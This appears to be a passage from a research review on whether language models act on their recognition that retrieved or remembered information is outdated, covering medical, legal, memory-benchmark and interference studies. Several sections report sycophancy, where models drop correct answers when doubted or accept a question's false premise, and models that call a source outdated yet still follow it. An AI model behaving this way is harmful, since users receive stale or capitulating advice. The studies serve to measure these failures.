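Ahmed and colleagues caution that neither set of labels shows that a model has learned what replaced the old recommendation. Both dates were in the prompt, so a model could produce sensible labels from the document's age alone. That would be useful, but it would not require any information about whether doctors had stopped recommending a particular treatment.

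### The labels do not predict the failures

Ahmed and colleagues then compared the labels each model had assigned with the answers it gave when the document had a neutral label and the prompt included the follow instruction. Llama had labelled the document superseded for all 53 of its questions, and it failed on 35. Qwen had labelled the document uncertain for 49 of its 51 questions, and it failed on 36 of those 49.

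In most of these failures, the model repeated the old recommendation. The judge classed 32 of Llama's 35 failures and 33 of Qwen's 36 as superseded answers, and the rest as unclear. So Llama showed an awareness-behaviour gap on 32 medical questions. It gave the current answer unaided, called the outdated document superseded, and then gave the outdated answer anyway.

Whether the label made a difference is a separate matter, which requires comparing these failure rates with the rates for documents without a warning.

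| | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 35/53 (66%) | 38/51 (75%) |
| Document labelled superseded (Llama) or uncertain (Qwen) | 35/53 (66%) | 36/49 (73%) |
| All other questions | none | 2/2 |

Llama applied the same label to every outdated document, so its two rates are identical because they describe the same 53 questions. The label therefore could not help predict which questions Llama would get wrong. Qwen's rates differ by about one percentage point, and the group without a warning contains only two questions, both of which Qwen got wrong.

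Of the two quantities from the first section, the experiment gives a clear value only for P(harmful | labelled outdated), which is 66% for Llama. It gives no usable value for the difference between labelled and unlabelled questions, because Llama has no unlabelled questions and Qwen has only two, far too few to estimate a rate. The results therefore support the claim that harm persists despite awareness, but they can't show whether awareness increases harm, reduces it or has no effect.

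In the control test, Llama correctly answered 86 of 87 questions with a current document in the prompt. It had wrongly labelled 39 of those documents as superseded, so it must have answered at least 38 of those 39 questions correctly. Labelling a document as superseded apparently did not affect Llama's answers, whether the label was right or wrong.

Llama might not have done better by acting on its labels. If it had ignored every document it labelled as superseded, it would have kept its correct answers when the document was outdated, but it would also have ignored 39 of the 87 current documents. Llama got more than a third of the medical questions wrong unaided, so some of those 39 would have corrected its mistakes.

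Qwen's labels would have been a much better guide to which documents to ignore. Ignoring every document it did not label current would have removed 77 outdated documents and only one current one. Although its wording was vaguer, Qwen is therefore the better example of a model whose answers did not reflect its useful judgements.

### The prompt told the model to follow the document

One objection to this interpretation is that the models did as they were told, since their instruction was "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". An employee given the same instruction might also repeat a recommendation they knew was old. On this view, the 66% and 73% figures measure obedience and are weak evidence of how a model weighs a warning.

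The results under the neutral prompt, which omits the follow instruction, show how far this objection goes. Llama labelled every outdated document as superseded, so all its failures under this prompt, 16 of 53 questions (30%), involved documents it had labelled. Under the same prompt, Qwen failed on 19 of 51 questions. Two of the 51 had documents without a warning, so it failed on 17 to 19 of the other 49 (35% to 39%).

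Ahmed and colleagues do not report these rates, but the rates can be calculated from the published counts. The instruction therefore accounts for about half of the failures, and the rest happened without it.

A weaker form of the objection remains, which is that a model might infer an unwritten instruction to follow the document, since people who put a document in front of a question usually want an answer based on it. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal and medical questions along with reference texts that they had altered to be misleading, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. Their prompt made this inference less likely by explicitly allowing the models to discount any text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

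The models still tended to trust the altered legal texts too much, especially the larger models. These texts were false rather than outdated, and Molfetta and colleagues inferred trust from the models' answers without asking them to label the texts. Their result makes it less plausible that models defer only when ordered to, but it does not show what happens after a model recognises a problem.

### The label was missing when the model answered

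A more serious objection is that the labels and the answers came from separate runs, as in HoH. When Llama answered the medical question, its prompt contained no warning, so the model could not have ignored one.

The two prompts also contained different information. The labelling prompt gave the date of the source and the date to judge it against. The answering prompt, as printed in the paper, gave the year of the document but no date for the question. To work out that the document was outdated, the model would have had to assume the current date and consider, without being asked, whether the recommendation still held.

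The experiment therefore shows that Llama can produce the right label when prompted for it and given the dates, but not whether it makes the same judgement when simply answering a question. It may never make the judgement in that case, or the judgement may have too little influence on the answer.

A better test would put the model's verdict in the answering prompt and compare the results with those from prompts where the verdict is missing or wrong. The two-line replies described in the first section come close to this, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report how often a model judged that the evidence no longer applied and then chose the old answer.

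### A source that the model calls a liar

A similar gap appears in a game about dishonest sources, where the two prompts do contain the same evidence. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models the history of a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options. In each round, one option earns a point and the other earns nothing. The model sees only what a "source" reported about the results.

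The source is accurate for the first four rounds. After that, it may start reporting the opposite of every result, and the two options may also swap values. If the reports reverse, either change could be the cause.

A "verified record" settles the question by showing how many points one round actually awarded. If the source reported 0 points for round 5 but the record shows 1, the source is lying, and under the rules of the game it will lie in every later round too.

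Rounds 7 and 8 introduce two new options, C and D. If the lying source reports 1 point for C and 0 for D, then D earns the point. C and D don't appear in the record, so a model can only work this out by concluding that the source is lying and then reversing its reports.

Nik Khah asked about the source's honesty in one prompt and about the new options in another. The prompts were identical up to the final question, and the model had to answer each with a single letter. The table shows the results for histories with a lying source. The last column includes only the histories where the model correctly identified the lie.

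| Models | Identified the lying source | Then chose the correct new option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | 93–100% | 12–20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | nearly 100% | 37–44% |

Guessing would be correct half the time. The Qwen models did far worse because they took the source's reports at face value in more than 80% of cases. Llama did better but still followed the lying source more than half the time.

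Nik Khah describes this as knowing without acting and compares it to a "knowing-doing gap" that Schmied and colleagues reported in 2025 for simple choice games. In those games, models stated the right reasoning but then took the greedy option.

The result answers part of the objection to the medical experiment. The models had the same evidence in both prompts, so a missing date or document can't explain the difference. But the prompt that asked them to choose an option did not include their own verdict. They also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write "the source is lying" before choosing, and had to identify the lie and reverse the report in one step.

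Results from another version of the prompt suggest that this mattered a great deal. That version included what had happened after round 4, including whether the source had begun to lie. Accuracy on the question about the new options was then about 99%, so the models could reverse a liar's reports when they were told the source was lying. They mostly failed at judging whether it was lying and applying that judgement in a single unwritten step. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with outdated evidence, since their larger models nearly always switched to the current answer once the prompt included when the old advice had stopped applying.

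### Accusing honest sources

In the game, the models also often accused honest sources of lying, much as Llama-8B labelled current medical documents as superseded. When nothing had changed, Qwen-72B called an honest source a liar 38% of the time and Llama-70B did so 26% of the time. When the options had swapped values, the rates were 58% and 48%. Nik Khah relies mainly on the 38% figure because the other three fail at least one strict reading of the checks he set in advance.

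Irrelevant details affected these verdicts. The Qwen models cleared an honest source less often when the record was about round 6 than when it was about round 5. Llama was more affected by which letter stood for "honest". The models rarely missed a lie, but their accusations were less reliable than their success rate on lying sources suggests.

The false accusations do not cancel out the gap. The Qwen models identified nearly every lying source, and telling them outright what had happened was enough to make them choose correctly. But because almost no lying sources went unnoticed, there is no useful comparison group. As in the medical experiment, the results show how often a model follows a source after identifying the problem, but not whether identifying it changed anything.

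An outdated document is harder to handle than a liar in this game. The liar is wrong every time, so the right response is always to reverse its report, whereas the document was once correct and much of it may still be true. A doctor who knows that a guideline is old may also not know what replaced it.

Both studies collected labels only from 2024 models. Ahmed and colleagues collected none from GPT-5.5, so its 74 lost medical answers show how easily an outdated document can mislead a newer model, but not whether the model recognised the document as outdated. Newer models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, which could put the missing verdict into the text, but neither study tested this.

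### Recognition and use in a legal task

Law offers a more realistic way to measure both abilities, because a lawyer who relies on an overruled case makes a visible mistake. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for professional work, includes a test with 401 scenarios involving overruled cases. The test measures whether a model recognises that a case has been overruled and whether it declines to draft a legal text that relies on that case.

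The combination of the two grades matters more than either grade alone. A model that drafts the text without noticing the overruling has failed to recognise outdated law, whereas one that points out the overruling and still relies on the case shows a gap between awareness and behaviour. If the warning comes first in the same reply, the model cannot have missed the overruling. Comparing how often models rely on the case with and without such a warning would also supply the comparison group that the medical labels lack.

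## Changing only the date, the expiry notice or the competing fact

The labels in the medical experiment could not show whether recognising a document as old changes how a model uses it. A better way to find causes is to change only one part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this with the date of the question, a notice of when the old advice expired, and a single outdated fact placed next to the current one.

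### The same document on two dates

The poisoning test compared outdated documents with current ones, so the documents differed both in what they recommended and in whether the recommendation still applied. To separate these differences, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identify when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw each old document twice, once with a question date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. The document, question, answer options and instructions were identical to the last character.

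The end of the *Chevron* doctrine illustrates this, though it may not be one of the 50. Suppose the document is a 2020 memo that relies on the doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled on 28 June 2024. The memo is still good advice if the prompt sets the date as March 2024, but wrong if the date is March 2025. The model states whether the memo applies and picks one of two fixed answers, such as "courts defer to the agency" or "courts decide for themselves", so nobody has to grade free text.

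The measure is the applicability gap:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R(valid) is the share of questions where the model picks the old answer at the earlier date, when the document is still valid. R(superseded) is the same share at the later date, after the document has been replaced. A perfect model always picks the old answer at the earlier date and never at the later one, so its gap, R(valid) − R(superseded), is 1 − 0 = 1. As an invented example, if a model picked the old answer for 45 of the 50 questions at the earlier date and for 39 at the later date, its gap would be 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

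The table shows the gaps for four models under neutral instructions, which did not tell them to follow the document. The brackets in the second column give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.22) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
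| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.24) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When only the date changed, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 questions, and Llama-70B did so on 7. The two small models may not have responded to the date at all.

These low gaps do not necessarily mean that the models often gave harmful answers. A model has a gap of zero if it always follows the document (1 − 1) or always rejects it (0 − 0). A model that always follows it gives outdated advice at the later date, while one that always rejects it answers correctly then but wrongly rejects advice that was valid at the earlier date. The published gaps do not show which of these the models were closer to.

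The prompt that gives only dates also leaves out the most important fact, which is that a court overruled *Chevron* between 2020 and March 2025. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models do not reliably infer from ordinary dates when a document stops applying, but no model could infer this reversal from the dates alone. It would need to have learned in training that the reversal happened, and roughly when. Meta gives December 2023 as the end of Llama 3.1's training data, so Llama could not have learned this.

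A low gap could therefore mean that a model never learned about the change, or that it did but failed to use the information. Asking each model separately when each recommendation changed would help distinguish the two.

### Adding the expiry date

The last two columns of the table come from prompts with a validity boundary, an explicit statement of when the guidance stopped applying. For the memo, this could be "This rule applied until 28 June 2024". The model then only has to check whether the question's date is before or after the boundary, without recalling the reversal.

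The two large models did this almost every time. Qwen-72B switched answers on all 50 questions in both formats, and Llama-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

A gap of 1.00 is possible only if the model picked the old answer every time before the boundary and never after it. Models with this gap therefore can't have called a document expired and then followed it anyway. When the boundary was stated in a sentence, Llama-70B's gap was 0.94, so it can have done this at most three times. In this task, large models with clear information about expiry showed almost no awareness-behaviour gap.

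The same result is evidence against the claim that awareness increases harm, because the expiry notice cannot have raised the rate of old answers after the boundary where that rate was zero. This argument does not work for the small models, since a larger gap could come either from more old answers at the earlier date or from fewer at the later one.

The small models had the same two dates to compare and did much worse. After subtracting switches in the wrong direction, Qwen-7B had 9 correct switches with the sentence and 21 with the table, while Llama-8B had 15 with the sentence and 14 with the table. These results would show an awareness-behaviour gap only if the models recognised that the document no longer applied and followed it anyway. They may instead have often misjudged whether it still applied.

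The small models' results show that they failed to use the expiry date, but not where the failure occurred. The verdicts in the models' replies could show this, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts matched the choices.

This task was easier than most real questions, even for the large models, because it had only two options and a model could reach the right answer by rejecting the old one.

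### Replacing an unrelated statement with the old fact

In the date experiment, the old document was always in the prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the current fact in the prompt and varied whether the old one was there too. They used part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents that store information and look it up later. The stored information is a list of numbered statements, and when two conflict, the one with the higher number is newer and replaces the other. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The benchmark counts Kyd as correct, although Beaumarchais actually wrote the play.

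The shorter of the two lists in the study has 455 statements and 100 questions, 74 of which involve an old and a new version of a fact. The team first used a keyword search to choose statements for the prompt. Raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the newest version was in the prompt every time.

This alone does not show that old facts lowered accuracy. At the lower limit, the search had already retrieved both versions for all 74 questions, so the longer prompts added only other statements. Accuracy also fell on the 26 questions with no old version, from 100% to 88.5%. Poikarayil and colleagues needed prompts of equal length to separate the effect of the old fact from that of extra text.

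The model received exactly four statements for each of the 74 questions. One version of the prompt had the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other version, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both versions included the rule that higher numbers replace lower ones and an instruction to trust the statements even where they contradict ordinary knowledge.

| Model | Correct without the old statement | Correct with the old statement |
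|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74/74 (100%) | 33/74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74/74 (100%) | 65/74 (87.8%) |

Without the old statement, both models were right every time. When it was added, Qwen2.5 answered 41 questions wrongly and Qwen3 nine. The benchmark's scoring classed all 50 errors as giving the old value, although on a stricter reading one reply mixes the old and new values. This is firmer evidence than the harmful grade in HoH because the old statement clearly caused the errors, even though the prompt also contained the newer statement and the rule for choosing between them.

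The result still does not show that the models recognised the old statement as outdated, because nobody asked them whether it was. One reply suggests that Qwen2.5 sometimes noticed that one answer had replaced another but confused which was newer. When asked who wrote *Our Mutual Friend*, it gave the benchmark's answer, Charles Darwin, and added "incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens".

### Obsolete facts that are true

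As the Charles Darwin example suggests, the experiment's main weakness is that many of the "updates" are absurd, while the old statements usually give the real answer. The updates include moving Germany to Africa, making Swedish the official language of Japan and marrying Elvis Presley to Charles the Bold. When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 the 74 questions without any statements, it got none of them right by the benchmark's standard. In all nine of its errors, Qwen3 reverted to a real-world fact, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia.

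Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the results establish that models are susceptible to these competing facts, but not that the facts are harmful because they are obsolete. The models may simply have been reluctant to state something false, which many users would consider a good quality.

Both models gave the benchmark's answer to all 74 questions when no statement in the prompt supported the real-world answer, so world knowledge was not enough on its own to cause the errors. The old statement may have led to errors by reinforcing what the model had already learned.

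Signs of this conflict appear even when the prompt omits the old statement. When asked for the capital of France, Qwen2.5 answered "Harare", described this as "replaced by a false statement" and then added "Paris", although its prompt did not mention Paris. The scoring counted the reply as correct because it contained "Harare".

An earlier version of the prompt, which encouraged the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure, made the conflict more visible. The table shows how Qwen2.5 answered the 74 questions.

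| Prompt | Old statement present? | Correct | Old answer | Unknown | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, encouraged "UNKNOWN" | No | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Earlier, encouraged "UNKNOWN" | Yes | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |
| Final | Yes | 33 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 replied "UNKNOWN" almost as often without the old statement as with it, so conflict between the two statements probably did not cause the abstentions. It also correctly answered all 26 questions that had no older version, most of which it could answer without any statements. The most likely explanation is that it abstained when the newest statement seemed false.

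Encouraging abstention did not help overall, either. It cut old answers from 41 to 27 but also cut correct ones from 33 to 9. Under the scoring used in HoH, where a wrong answer cancels out a right one, the score would fall from −0.11 to −0.24.

In ordinary use, too, the old fact is often the one a model knows from training. A model trained before June 2024, for example, would have learned that Lord de Mauley was Master of the Horse. But his replacement by Lord Ashton was plausible, so a model has much less reason to doubt it than to doubt that Harare is the capital of France.

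Poikarayil and colleagues suggest either reversing the order of the statements, so that the true one is sometimes newer, or using unfamiliar names. If the effect came only from age, the models should make as many mistakes when the older statement is false as when it is true.

### Old values with no advantage in truth

Research on proactive interference comes close to this test. Psychologists use the term for earlier information disrupting the recall of later information, as when someone types an old password after changing it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a classic memory experiment to language models, using values that are neither true nor false.

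The model reads a long stream of entries, each pairing a category with a word. The entries for "visual art" might be Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and seascape, mixed in with entries for other categories. The model has to give the last word for each category. For visual art this is "seascape", and world knowledge gives the model no reason to prefer an earlier word such as "Pollock".

The main test used 46 categories with 3 to 400 words each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the word count doubled, and approached zero in many models. With few earlier words, models that erred usually returned a word that had come just before the correct one. With many more, they also returned much earlier words and some that were not in the prompt.

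Longer streams also mean longer prompts, so Wang and Sun ran another test that kept the prompt length fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly almost every time with two categories but less than 5% of the time with 46. Length alone can't explain that drop, although reporting 46 answers may be harder than reporting two for reasons unrelated to old values.

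In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models and also asked for the *first* word in each category. Average accuracy on the last word fell from 94% with three words per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first word was higher, at 96% with 50 words and 25% with 300. The newest information was recalled less accurately than the oldest, so the models were not just losing track of a long text. In 56% of the errors on the last word, the models gave an earlier word from the same category, and in most of the others they gave no word.

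These experiments show that old values can cause errors without being true or familiar. But they also suggest that many of the errors in the memory test occurred because the earlier statements were usually true. With two earlier words per category, models were right 94% of the time on average, whereas Qwen2.5-7B was right only 45% of the time with a single earlier statement that was usually true. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. This kind of interference is probably a bigger problem for a hospital log with hundreds of blood pressure readings than for a search that returns one old article and one new one.

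*Lost with a Map* (2026), a study of dialogues, provides more direct evidence that models draw their answers from particular earlier passages. Blocking eight models from attending to the place where the dialogue had introduced a relevant value reduced their accuracy from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other stretches of the same length made almost no difference. Swapping in a matching passage with a different value could also shift the models' preference to that value.

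Models vary widely in how well they resist interference. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy on the last word across all stream lengths as a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 87. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, scored 22.

That last score, 22, is what a model would get if it were always right with three words per category and always wrong with ten or more, and the smaller reasoning model o4-mini scored exactly the same. Such a sudden drop could reflect a technical problem, such as running out of space for the answer. Wang and Sun had that problem with reasoning models and could test them only up to about 100 words per category. Within that range, reasoning helped in only one of four pairs of models. Both studies predate the strongest current models.

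### Telling a model to ignore old values

Wang and Sun also tested whether instructions could reduce the interference. Late in the stream, they inserted an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a category. With 100 words per category, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Many of the remaining errors were words from just before the instruction, so it seems to have drawn the model's attention to the words it was meant to rule out.

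In another version, models first had to state where in the text the answer would be. They correctly said it was at the very end, but their accuracy hardly changed. Unlike the medical labels, this statement was in the model's context when it answered. But knowing that the newest values are near the end is much less specific than recognising that "Pollock" is out of date, and the model still had to find the last entry for each of 46 categories.

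An invented exchange worked better than these instructions. Wang and Sun inserted a user's request for the current values and an assistant's answer, followed by a new request with the remaining entries. This made the earlier entries look like part of a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 words per category as it had with 30 to 45 words and no such exchange. But the model also gives less weight to everything before the invented exchange, including facts that may still be valid.

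Models can therefore be told that information is old in very different ways. An expiry notice applies to one document, and the model only has to compare two dates. The rule in the memory test is more general, since the model has to notice that two statements conflict, compare their numbers and choose the one with the higher number. An instruction to forget requires the model to screen out many similar entries. Failure after an expiry notice is the clearest case of a model not acting on information about expiry, and in Ahmed and colleagues' test it was common only in the 7B and 8B models.

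Failing to infer that a document has expired is a different problem, and it affected the large models too. It is probably more common in practice, because an old web page often has a date but no notice that its advice has lapsed. Making models follow expiry notices more reliably would not help with such a page unless something in the system added the notice.

HoH falls between these cases. Its prompts have no expiry notices, but if a later passage names Lord de Mauley's successor, the model can infer that he has left his post without having memorised when he left. Missing information is therefore a less plausible explanation for the errors in HoH than for those in the test with dates only. Adding an expiry notice to the old passages in HoH would show how many of the errors come from failing to make that inference and how many remain when the prompt states that the passage is outdated.

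## Assistants that remember their users

People rarely tell an assistant when something they said earlier is out of date. They mention a new flat or a new job, and the assistant has to work out which of its stored notes are no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 400 changes of this kind. Some models recognised a change when asked about it but answered other questions about the same scenario as if nothing had changed. Given the models' scores, this must have happened many times, but the scores don't show whether recognising a change made such failures more or less likely. Many of the failures may also have happened because the question was worded as if the old fact were still true.

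### A cyclist with a broken leg

In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for gear recommendations. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user doesn't mention cycling this time, but the broken leg rules out cycling to work for now.

Chao and colleagues test each change with three questions, which makes 1,200 in total:

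- The recognition question asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike. An answer passes if it shows awareness that this may no longer be true.
- The false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. To pass, the answer has to challenge the premise or bring up the new situation.
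- The help request depends on the new fact but mentions neither remark. The user asks for a commute plan for the week, and the plan passes only if it suits someone with a broken leg.

The two remarks appear in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and nothing else in it relates to the change. The researchers dated the questions to a time when the new fact should still apply, so there is no reason to assume that the leg has healed. They put each question to the model in a separate run.

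Half of the scenarios involve direct invalidation, where both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The other half involve knock-on invalidation, where a change in one part of the user's life makes a fact about another part outdated, as the broken leg does with the commute.

Knock-on cases require an extra inference and sometimes guesswork. In another of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday.

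### Recognising a change and using it

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. Each figure covers 200 scenarios.

| Model | Invalidation | Recognition question | False-premise question | Help request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Knock-on | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 76 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Knock-on | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
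| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 35 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Knock-on | 9 | 2 | 17 |

On direct invalidation, all three models did better at recognising the change than at using it. The gap was largest for Qwen, which scored 37 percentage points higher on the recognition question than on the help request. GPT-5.4's main problem was recognition. It recognised only 70 of the 200 changes and failed 142 of the help requests, so at least 72 of those failures involved changes it hadn't recognised.

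Some systems acted correctly more often than they recognised the change. With knock-on invalidation, GPT-5.4 passed 17% of help requests and 9% of recognition questions. Several memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and search them when a question arrives, showed the same pattern on direct invalidation. LiCoMemory scored 22.5% on help and 15.5% on recognition, and Zep scored 19% and 10%.

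Chao and colleagues suggest that recognition and use rely on partly independent mechanisms, but there are simpler explanations. A help request doesn't mention the old fact, so a memory system may retrieve only the new one and give suitable advice without comparing the two. A model can also pass by luck. For example, it might recommend a taxi because the meeting is important, and that advice would also suit a user with a broken leg.

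### How often a model recognised a change and then ignored it

The scores are averages from separate runs, and Chao and colleagues don't report how often a model passed both the recognition question and the help request for the same scenario. On direct invalidation, Qwen passed 152 of 200 recognition questions (76%) and 78 of 200 help requests (39%), so it could have passed both in as few as 30 scenarios or as many as 78.

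| Scenarios | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, help request passed | 30 | 78 |
| Recognised, help request failed | 122 | 74 |
| Not recognised, help request passed | 48 | 0 |
| Not recognised, help request failed | 0 | 48 |

Qwen recognised the change and still failed the help request in at least 74 scenarios and at most 122, so P(failed | recognised) is between 49% and 80%. The same calculation gives 23% to 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 17% to 100% for GPT-5.4, a range that is hardly informative.

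We can tell almost nothing from the averages about whether models fail more or less often when they recognise a change. At one extreme, Qwen could have failed 49% of help requests where it recognised the change and 100% where it didn't. At the other, the rates would be 80% and 0%. Publishing each model's counts for the four combinations of recognition and failure would settle the question.

A failed help request does not always mean that the model used the old fact, either. Answers fail if they are too generic or vague, such as a list of commuting tips that would suit anyone. The automatic judge was also strict. People checked 80 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave to help requests and accepted 42. The judge had rejected 7 of those 42, and it had accepted none of the answers that people rejected. If it was equally strict with Qwen, the model's true score would be about 47%. There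 would then be at least 58 or so scenarios, rather than 74, in which Qwen recognised the fact as outdated but still failed the help request.

That is still a large number, but the model did not necessarily disregard something it had noticed. The recognition question names the bicycle, which points the model to the relevant part of a very long history and to what it should check. The help request gives no such pointer. As with the medical labels, the model may make the judgement only when asked. Chao and colleagues found that, in two Qwen models, correct answers to help requests went with relatively more attention to the newer conversation. This fits the explanation, although the evidence is only correlational.

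### The new fact was there, but so was the old one

To find out where memory systems go wrong, Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and answered all three questions from the same stored notes.

| | Recognition question | False-premise question | Help request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence among the 20 notes retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
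| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| Answer failed although new evidence was retrieved | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

LightMem usually found the new evidence, but most of the answers still failed. Part of the problem arose earlier, when the system stored the new remark. In 60.5% of cases, the three existing notes it retrieved for comparison included the old one, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store, with neither marked as outdated.

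The 56.1% figure is the failure rate on the recognition question, so it counts cases where the model had the new evidence and still did not recognise that the old fact was outdated. It does not measure a gap between awareness and behaviour. LightMem's overall scores on direct invalidation are better evidence of such a gap. It passed 105 of 200 recognition questions but only 2 of 200 false-premise questions, so in at least 103 scenarios it recognised the change in one run and went along with the old fact in another.

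In one published trace of such a scenario, a user who had been based in Seattle later talked about settling into a place in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources on the assumption that the user lived in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle. The search for that request ranked the old note first and the best note about Austin tenth. A separate help request also failed, in this case because the search returned no notes about Austin.

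In another trace, a user who used to see friends twice a week had started night shifts and was usually free only one evening a week. When asked to schedule two meetups, the system acknowledged the night shifts in its answer but still failed the test. This single case is more informative than most of the averages because the model can't have overlooked the new fact. The same system correctly handled a help request about the same user, warning against committing to sessions on two evenings a week.

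Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, instead found that most errors on STALE and three other memory benchmarks occurred when the system had not retrieved enough evidence for the correct answer. These errors made up 47% to 66% of all cases, while wrong answers with enough evidence made up only 6% to 14%. By contrast, Chao and colleagues' figures imply that more than half of all LightMem's answers were wrong even though the new evidence was present.

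The different criteria for retrieval probably explain much of the disagreement. Chao and colleagues count the new evidence as retrieved if it appears anywhere among 20 notes, while Xiang and colleagues require the retrieved text to be sufficient for the answer. A note about utilities in Austin might meet only the looser standard. In many of the cases where the model seems to ignore evidence, it may therefore not have been given clear evidence.

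### When the question assumes the old fact

The false-premise scores are by far the worst, even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognised 92% of direct changes but resisted only 30% of the premises. A natural explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If this is the cause, models would accept other false premises just as readily, and the failure has little to do with outdated information.

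LightMem's results provide some support for this. The system retrieved new evidence equally often for recognition and false-premise questions, and ranked the old note first about equally often, yet its failure rate rose from 56% on recognition questions to 99% on false-premise questions. Differences in retrieval can't easily explain that increase, so the wording of the question must matter a great deal.

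The wording changes more than the social pressure, however. The false-premise question also requests something that only makes sense if the old fact is true, such as a new cycling route. A model that supplies the route is doing what it was asked, much as the models in the medical experiment followed an instruction to prefer the document. The premise is also the most recent statement in the prompt, so a model that accepts it could be treating it as an update. If someone says today that a user lives in Seattle, the user may have moved back.

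The benchmark's instructions call for false-premise questions in the third person, as if an evaluator were asking the assistant about the user. Any deference the model shows is therefore to the question's writer rather than the user, and the scores may not carry over to users who make false assumptions about their own lives. People presumably do that less often. A fairer test would compare "the user cycles every day, so suggest a route" with a plain request for a cycling route. If the model failed just as often on the plain request, the stated premise would not be the cause.

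Deference to the current question also can't explain errors when the question contains no premise to defer to. One part of MemSyco-Bench gives the assistant a preference that the user has since replaced. For example, a user who once disliked music theory later asks to study chord progressions, and the final question doesn't mention the old dislike. With the full conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 56%. When DeepSeek relied on notes from a memory system, the rate rose to 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

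Xiang and colleagues call this "memory-induced sycophancy", because the model goes along with something the user once said. The term fits poorly when a preference has changed, since a sycophantic model would follow the new one. A simpler explanation for these errors is that the model fails to identify which preference is current.

The results of their follow-up test fit ordinary sycophancy better. After DeepSeek answered, the researchers asked "Are you sure?" and let it reconsider. Average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system, and accuracy on the questions about replaced preferences fell in every set-up. Accuracy can fall only if correct answers become wrong, so the model must often have abandoned a good answer when someone seemed to doubt it. Xiang and colleagues instead conclude that the challenge reinforces answers shaped by memory.

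With the full conversation in the prompt, a general warning to use memory only when appropriate raised DeepSeek's score by 32 points on questions where a stored preference conflicted with verified evidence. But the warning also lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on requests that called for personal advice, where the model should have used what it had stored.

False-premise failures and failed help requests should be counted separately, because a model could learn to challenge premises without getting any better at using a new fact unprompted. Both kinds of failure can occur even when the model correctly recognises that information is outdated. Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM and the system proposed by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PACMI* both check a question's premises against the stored facts before the model answers.

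### Plain updates and later models

Models do much better when a change is explicit. In *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark of operations such as updating and forgetting, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stale-value rates of only 1.6% to 3.0% in long conversations. All three are older than the best models in STALE, so STALE's difficulty comes largely from implicit changes.

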